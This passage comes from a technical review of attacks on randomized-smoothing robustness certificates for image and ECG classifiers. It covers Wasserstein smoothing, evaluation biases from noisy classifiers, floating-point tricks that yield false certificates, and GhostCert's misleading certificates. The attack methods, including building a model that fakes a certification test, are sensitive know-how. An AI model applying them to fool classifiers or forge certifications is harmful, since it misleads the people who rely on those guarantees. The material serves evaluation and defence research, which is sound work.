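On the network that Wong and colleagues had trained to resist attacks, the correction sometimes made the attack much weaker. Accuracy under Frank–Wolfe with the correction rose from 4.8% at a budget of 0.1 to 39.6% at 0.5, although a larger budget can't make the best possible attack weaker. Without the correction, accuracy was below 1% at every budget. Applying the pixel limit at every step, as Hu and colleagues do, should avoid this kind of failure.

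On that network, with a budget of 0.1, exact projection reduced accuracy to 1.1%. Projected Sinkhorn left accuracy at 95.0%, because the network had learned to resist that weak attack and little else.

On undefended MNIST networks, the two improved attacks look about equally strong. The accuracies under exact projection imply that an attack needs a budget of about 0.13 on the average digit, close to the 0.135 that Hu and colleagues measured. Wegel and colleagues also present a PGD attack that takes much less computation than earlier ones.

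### An attack on Wasserstein smoothing

Levine and Feizi tested their flow-noise defence with the 2019 attack, before either of the stronger ones existed. They changed how the attack estimates gradients, averaging softmax outputs over 128 draws of flow noise, and kept its other settings. For each MNIST digit, the test ran as follows:

1. Take up to 200 PGD steps, projecting each with projected Sinkhorn.
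2. Start with a radius of 0.3 and multiply it by 1.1 every 10 steps.
3. At every step, classify the altered digit by majority vote over 10,000 noise draws.
4. Stop at the first wrong answer or abstention, and record the current radius.

Each check uses 10,000 draws, so a digit that survives all 200 steps needs two million passes through the network for the checks alone. The test slightly favours the attacker, who gets up to 200 chances at a random error and also wins if the classifier abstains. With this many draws, the advantage matters only for digits already close to a change of class.

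With σ = 0.01, the smoothed classifier withstood attacks up to a median radius about 100 times its median certified radius of 0.0132. The classifier was more robust than the undefended network, a network that first turns every pixel black or white, and a network with certified resistance to small pixel changes. It was also more robust at small radii than the network Wong and colleagues had trained against the attack, but less robust at large ones. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, smoothing was again more robust than no defence but less robust than training against the attack.

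The factor of 100 probably overstates how far the attacker had to move the digits. The search starts at a radius of 0.3, which is 23 times the median certified radius, so it cannot record a success at any smaller radius. The recorded radius is also the limit on how far the attacker could move brightness, and the attacker may have moved it less. If the attack used 22% of its budget here, as it did on the undefended network, a digit successfully attacked at a radius of 1.3 had moved by only about 0.29, which is still more than 20 times the median certified radius.

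A better attack could lower the figure further. The network that seemed more robust than smoothing at large radii fell to 1.1% accuracy under exact projection. Smoothing may be less fragile, since its base classifier never trained on the weak attack and so could not adapt to it. But Hu and colleagues and Wu and colleagues tested their attacks only on networks without smoothing, and nobody seems to have tried them on Levine and Feizi's defence since.

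Combining them would be fairly simple, because the noise affects the gradient but not the projection. Random errors in the gradient could still cause trouble for Frank–Wolfe, which moves brightness to wherever the estimated gradient is highest, and an error will sometimes determine where that is. Exact projection has an advantage because it works with short steps, so errors can partly cancel over many of them, while projected Sinkhorn needs long steps.

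### Attacks on heartbeat signals

For a signal with one value at each moment, the Wasserstein distance is the sum of the absolute flows between neighbouring values, as in the row of four pixels. Wang and colleagues use this formula to attack networks that classify ECGs. When a gradient step takes the signal outside the budget, they repeatedly adjust it in the direction that reduces the distance fastest, until it is back inside. The result may not be the nearest signal within the budget.

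This projection can be slow and can end at a poor point, so they first limit how far each value can move from the original. With well-chosen limits, the attack succeeded on up to 100% of signals in one dataset, 74% in another and 62% in a third. Success rates sometimes fell when the limits were loosened, which means the search was missing changes that would have worked.

Wang and colleagues then tried flow noise with σ = 0.1 on altered signals that had already fooled a network, so accuracy without smoothing was zero. Averaging the network's outputs over 100 noise draws restored some accuracy when the alterations were small. The benefit shrank as the Wasserstein distance grew and was limited beyond about 0.06. When each value could differ from the original by up to 0.2, smoothing helped very little at any distance.

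The alterations seem to come from attacks on the networks without smoothing. An attacker who took the noise into account could probably do more damage, which makes the result look worse for the defence. But the noise may have caused many of the errors. On MNIST, flow noise with σ = 0.1 reduced majority-vote accuracy to 49% with no attack. A test on altered signals alone can't separate the effect of the attack from that of the noise, because it doesn't measure how often the smoothed networks classify the original signals correctly.

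## What do successful and failed attacks show about the guarantees?

Under a dataset budget, the worst case is the lowest accuracy that any attack within the budget can cause. It is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy left by the best known attack. For example, the classifier with σ = 0.5 has a clean accuracy of 70% and a certified accuracy of 50.3% at a budget of 0.25. If the best known attack within that budget leaves 60%, the worst case is between 50.3% and 60%. A stronger attack or a tighter proof would narrow this range.

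For a majority vote on one picture, the certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and any successful attack gives an upper bound, as *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains.

An attack that reduced accuracy to 48% would contradict the certificate. Before concluding that the theorem is wrong, an evaluator should check whether the attack stayed within the budget, whether chance in the noise samples explains the result, and whether the noise added matches the noise the proof assumes.

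### What keeps the two ends apart

The certificate may be loose because it allows for base classifiers worse than the real one. A tighter proof can establish this, but a failed attack can't. For the dataset of identical pictures with a success probability of 0.9, the flat-boundary gain curve reduced the largest possible loss from 19.7 points to 16.6, so 3.1 points of the general limit were slack.

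Delattre, Caillon and colleagues think the smoothness of real networks explains part of the gap, because their approximate radii, which account for that smoothness, came closer to the robustness they measured with PGD. They acknowledge that their PGD results probably overstate robustness, because the attack should have targeted the smoothed classifier directly.

A weak attack can create a much larger gap. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) re-examined a defence that randomly resizes and pads each image. An attack on an average of 21 fixed versions of the network reduced accuracy on ImageNet to 36%. An attack that followed the gradient of the average loss over all the random versions reduced it to 1%, with the same limit on how much each image could change.

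An evaluator can check whether an attack is weak by running it where the best possible result is known. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing a two-class linear classifier, which has a flat boundary, doesn't change its predictions, and that the certified radius equals the exact distance to the boundary. If an attack needs a perturbation much larger than that radius, the attack or the sampling is at fault. The earlier flat-boundary dataset, on which the best attack takes exactly ψ(ε), could serve as the same test for a dataset budget.

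Real networks need other checks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends trying at least 10,000 random changes of the permitted size on each picture. These should succeed less often than a gradient attack. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* proposes a grid search. The evaluator picks one to six directions in pixel space, tests a grid of points along them, and runs PGD within the space they span. On an undefended network, PGD with 10 restarts found every vulnerable picture. On a defence known to spoil gradients, one PGD run found 63% of the vulnerable pictures and the grid found 95%. The method needs a classifier that gives repeatable answers, so an evaluator would have to freeze the smoothing noise first.

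Sampling can also leave a gap between the certified radius and the smallest successful attack, because the number of draws caps the certified radius for Gaussian noise as it does for flow noise. With 100,000 draws and 99.9% confidence, Cohen and colleagues' method can't certify a radius above about 3.8σ, even if no attack could succeed. Repeating the calculation with more draws would show how much of the gap comes from this cap.

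### Checking until something goes wrong

An evaluator who checks a randomized classifier after every step of an attack, and stops at the first error, will record successes that the attack didn't cause. Suppose a single-draw classifier gets a picture right with probability 0.9, and a 20-step attack has no effect. The chance of 20 correct answers in a row is 0.9²⁰, or 12%, so the evaluator would report an 88% success rate even though the classifier's error rate on that picture stayed at 10%.

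Majority voting reduces the problem but doesn't always remove it. The next table gives the chance of at least one wrong majority in 20 checks of an unchanged picture, when there are two classes and p is the probability of a correct answer on one draw:

| Draws per check | p = 0.90 | p = 0.55 | p = 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 0% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0% | about 1% | 99.7% |
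| 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 36% |

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* measured how repeated attempts affect accuracy on CIFAR-10 by running 100,000 noisy copies of each test image through a base classifier and grouping the predictions into votes. The share of images classified correctly on every attempt fell as the number of attempts grew, even with 100 copies per vote. With fixed noise, the share stayed constant because repeating a query always gave the same prediction.

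Some attackers can exploit this, so it is more than a counting error. A spammer who can submit the same picture many times may need only one wrong answer, but the certificate for single-draw smoothing covers one attempt. If certified accuracy is 50.3%, Jensen's inequality guarantees only at least a 3.2% (0.503⁵) chance that five independent attempts on a random picture all give the right answer.

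When the certificate concerns one attempt, the evaluation should also score only one. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) avoids the bias by using one fixed set of noise vectors throughout each series of attacks. This makes attacks comparable, but the smoothing certificate doesn't cover fixed noise that the attacker knows. Kumar and colleagues avoid both problems by choosing the altered picture first and then scoring it once on new noise.

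For combining several attacks, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* advises counting an image as robust only if it survives all of them. When scores are noisy, picking the attack that appears strongest creates the same selection bias as picking a magnitude, so the evaluator should again score the chosen attack on new draws.

Too few draws can also hide real failures. If an attack lowers p to 0.45, the correct class still wins a 100-draw vote about 13% of the time, and the image then seems to survive the attack. Noisy gradients hide more failures, because the attacker never finds the damaging change. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) therefore recommends averaging gradients over many queries instead of averaging the results of many failed attacks.

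### Abstentions and unlucky certificates

An attack can make a majority-vote classifier abstain without leaving the certified region. Suppose p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, so the certified radius is 0.64. In the worst case, a change of length 0.6 lowers p to 0.53. The correct class is still the most likely, as the certificate requires. But with 100 draws, Cohen and colleagues' voting rule at its usual setting requires 67 votes for one class to give an answer, so the classifier abstains more than 99% of the time. An evaluator who counts abstentions as successful attacks will find many inside certified regions, but none of them contradicts the theorem. Cohen and colleagues point out this weakness and suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the winning class keeps a clear lead.

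At Cohen and colleagues' usual setting, each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so 10,000 certificates could include about 10 false ones on average. One adversarial example inside a certified radius is therefore weak evidence against the method. Measuring p again with many new draws would show whether the original estimate was off by chance. When Cohen and colleagues corrected an ImageNet accuracy curve for such errors, it barely changed.

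The certificate for a dataset budget has a different pattern of error because it rests on one estimate of clean accuracy. The 0.1% therefore applies once, to the whole figure.

Mistakes in the statistics can make false certificates more common. Some methods get a larger radius by estimating the probability of the runner-up class as well as the winner's. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues show that dividing the permitted error between only those two classes is invalid, because the draws used to estimate the probabilities also determine which class is the runner-up. The safe correction divides the error among all the classes, of which ImageNet has 1,000. To divide it fewer ways, they use a first set of draws to sort the classes into groups, usually three to five.

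### How wide is the gap for majority votes?

Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*, tested three attacks on smoothed ImageNet classifiers. The attacker saw only the winning class and could make up to 2,000 queries per picture. On 200 pictures, the attacks needed changes at least 30 times as large as the certified radii to succeed.

Several details suggest that much of this factor came from the attacks. All three search for the boundary between classes by repeatedly halving an interval, which goes wrong when answers near the boundary are random. Smoothing with fewer draws therefore withstood the attacks better, although it gives smaller certificates. More noise increased the certified radii but did little for measured robustness. Maho and colleagues conclude that settings that give large certificates are often not the ones that hinder these attacks.

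Cullen, Liu and colleagues used gradients and the certificates themselves. Their attack has two stages:

1. While the classifier still returns the original class, calculate the certified radius at the current point. No class change can lie inside it, so step just beyond it.
2. After reaching a wrong class, calculate the certified radius there. Every point inside it has the same wrong class, so move back towards the original picture by slightly less than that radius, and repeat.

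For example, suppose an image has a certified radius of 0.6 and the predicted class changes at a distance of 1.0. The attacker's first step moves the image 0.61, just past that radius. If the certified radius at the new point is 0.3, the second step brings the total distance to 0.92. If the third step overshoots to 1.3, where the wrong class has a certified radius of 0.2, the attacker can move back to about 1.1 and the image will still be misclassified.

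They compared this attack with others on smoothed ResNet-18 classifiers. The figures below are for σ = 0.5 and show how far successful perturbations exceeded the certified radius, with success rates in brackets. DeepFool is a fast attack that treats the classifier's decision boundary as flat at each step.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided by certificates | 82% (90%) | 56% (91%) | 127% (63%) |
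| PGD | 96% (91%) | 72% (92%) | 211% (82%) |
| Carlini–Wagner | 364% (93%) | 432% (98%) | 4,747% (53%) |
| DeepFool | 2,417% (9%) | 504% (88%) | 654% (56%) |

On CIFAR-10, the nearest class change is therefore typically no more than about 1.6 times the certified distance. The Carlini–Wagner attack alone would have given a factor of more than five. On ImageNet, the certificate-guided attack reduced the apparent factor from 48 to 2.3, though the comparison isn't exact because the attacks succeeded on different pictures. It also failed on 37% of ImageNet pictures, probably those hardest to attack, so 2.3 may be too low.

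These results suggest that a gap of 30 reflects weak attacks more than a loose certificate, although Maho and colleagues used other networks and less noise. They also give reason to distrust the hundredfold gap for Wasserstein smoothing, because the attack behind it probably left most of its budget unused.

### When rounding breaks the proof

Smoothing certificates assume exact arithmetic, but computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits. Voráček and Hein (2023), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, exploit the difference with a picture of one pixel. Their base classifier takes the noisy value x and checks whether

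(x − a) + a = x, where a = 210/255

This is always true in exact arithmetic. Rounding on a computer can make it false, but a value produced by adding noise to *a* nearly always passes the test. When the original pixel is 0, only 46% of noisy values pass.

With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 draws, the base classifier gives the same answer every time at brightness a. From these answers, Voráček and Hein certify a radius of 1.26 using a simple, cautious confidence bound; the standard Clopper–Pearson bound would give 1.9. But the majority answer is different at brightness 0, which is about 0.82 away and so within the certified radius. The proof assumes that noisy copies of nearby pictures overlap, so that the base classifier can't reliably tell which picture a copy came from. Rounding breaks this assumption because it leaves a trace of the original value that a classifier can detect.

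Voráček and Hein extend the trick to full images. They construct a classifier with a certified radius of 3 on each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, even though each image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A company could use such a model to fake a certification test.

Voráček and Hein's repair rounds noisy values to a fixed grid and uses random integers to sample them with the correct probabilities. The one-pixel classifier then gets a certified radius of only 0.6, which is consistent with the adversarial example. Reusing the noise across pictures keeps the running time almost unchanged, at 9.87 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture instead of 9.82. The old and new certified accuracies differed by at most 0.4 percentage points on an ordinary ResNet-110, and Voráček and Hein found no substantial differences on the ordinary models they tested. Existing results are therefore probably close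 to correct, but only the repaired procedure rules out false certificates for models deliberately built to produce them.

The problem carries over to dataset budgets because the proof of Theorem 1 relies on the same overlap. In another of their examples, the base classifier checks every pixel of a CIFAR-10 picture for traces of one stored original. With σ = 1, it almost always accepts noisy copies of that original. Raising 512 random pixels by one brightness level, a change of length 0.09, cuts the acceptance rate to about 20%. If that picture were the whole dataset, accuracy would fall by about 80 points, while ψ(0.09) permits a loss of less than 4 points.

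Nobody seems to have tried this against Wasserstein smoothing. Its Laplace noise does not obviously protect it, since Voráček and Hein note that rounding errors in standard Laplace samplers have broken guarantees in differential privacy. The repair would also need adapting, because pictures no longer share a grid once each one's brightness is scaled to one.

### Certificates for wrong answers

A certificate guarantees that a classifier's answer is stable, not that it is correct. Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, look for altered pictures that a smoothed classifier gets wrong with a large certified radius. Their attack, GhostCert, follows gradients averaged over noise but changes only the regions that most affect the classifier's answer. The edges of these regions match objects in the picture.

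In one ImageNet example, the original image had a certified radius of 0.40. GhostCert made a change of length 4 that gave the image a wrong class with a certified radius of 1.23. The Shadow Attack, an earlier method, needed a change of length 13.28 to get a radius of 1.14. Against a smoothed ensemble of three networks with σ = 0.25, GhostCert changed the class of nearly every image, compared with about 40% for the Shadow Attack.

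Vo and colleagues stress that none of this invalidates the certificates. The original picture's certificate guarantees one class within a distance of 0.40, and the altered picture's certificate guarantees another class within 1.23. The two would contradict each other only if the pictures were less than 1.63 apart, and they are not. The attack does show that a large certified radius is poor evidence that a picture is genuine.

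### Does certification improve security?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, and may harm it by giving users false confidence. Their central point is that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest change of class. Someone who receives a picture doesn't know its true class, so they can't use the certificate to tell whether an attacker has already altered it. The paper's extreme example is a random classifier that returns one class with probability 0.75 for every input, which would be useless even though all its predictions would be certified.

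They also consider the opposing view that even an incomplete guarantee improves security, and that current methods are for technical users who understand the limits. They reply that people may treat a "guarantee" as complete and neglect other protections, but they leave testing how users understand certificates to future research.

Cullen, Liu and colleagues recommend keeping certificates and class probabilities secret, since an attacker can use them to find smaller input changes that fool the classifier. Secrecy would hinder an attacker who sees only the classifier's answers, but it would do little against one who has the network and knows the noise level, because that attacker can calculate the certificates.

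A certificate may also cover a different kind of change from the one an attacker makes. For a CIFAR-10 picture, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers changing every pixel value by the same amount only up to 0.5/√3,072, or about 2.3 of the 255 brightness levels. Cullen, Montague and colleagues use this kind of conversion to warn that attackers needn't use the distance measure the defender chose.

### What carries over to Wasserstein budgets

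The conversion also works for image budgets. Moving brightness from one pixel to another changes the picture by an ℓ2 distance of √2 times the amount moved, and the brightness always travels at least one pixel. An MNIST digit has a total brightness of about 100, so an ℓ2 radius of 1 covers an image budget of 1/(100√2), or about 0.007. The best published median radius for flow noise is nearly twice as large, at 0.0132.

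Certificate-guided attacks should also work against flow noise. Blending an altered picture with the original shrinks the Wasserstein distance between them in proportion, so the second stage can move straight back towards the original without solving a transport problem. Under a dataset budget, single-draw smoothing gives no radius for each picture, but the attacker can still use the worst-case gain curve to decide which pictures to skip. With σ = 0.5, for example, a picture with p = 0.99 can never yield a gain of more than about 0.50 per unit of magnitude, so the attacker can skip all 16 PGD runs on it if the threshold γ is higher than that. Neither idea appears to have been tested in the published attacks.

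Misleading certificates are possible whenever the defender certifies individual predictions, including with Wasserstein smoothing. GhostCert's ℓ2 results don't measure how much brightness an attacker would have to move to create one. The dataset certificate for single-draw smoothing avoids this problem because the defender estimates clean accuracy by comparing answers with true labels, so a classifier whose answers are stable but wrong gets a low certified accuracy. But a user still can't tell from that figure whether the answer for a particular picture is right.
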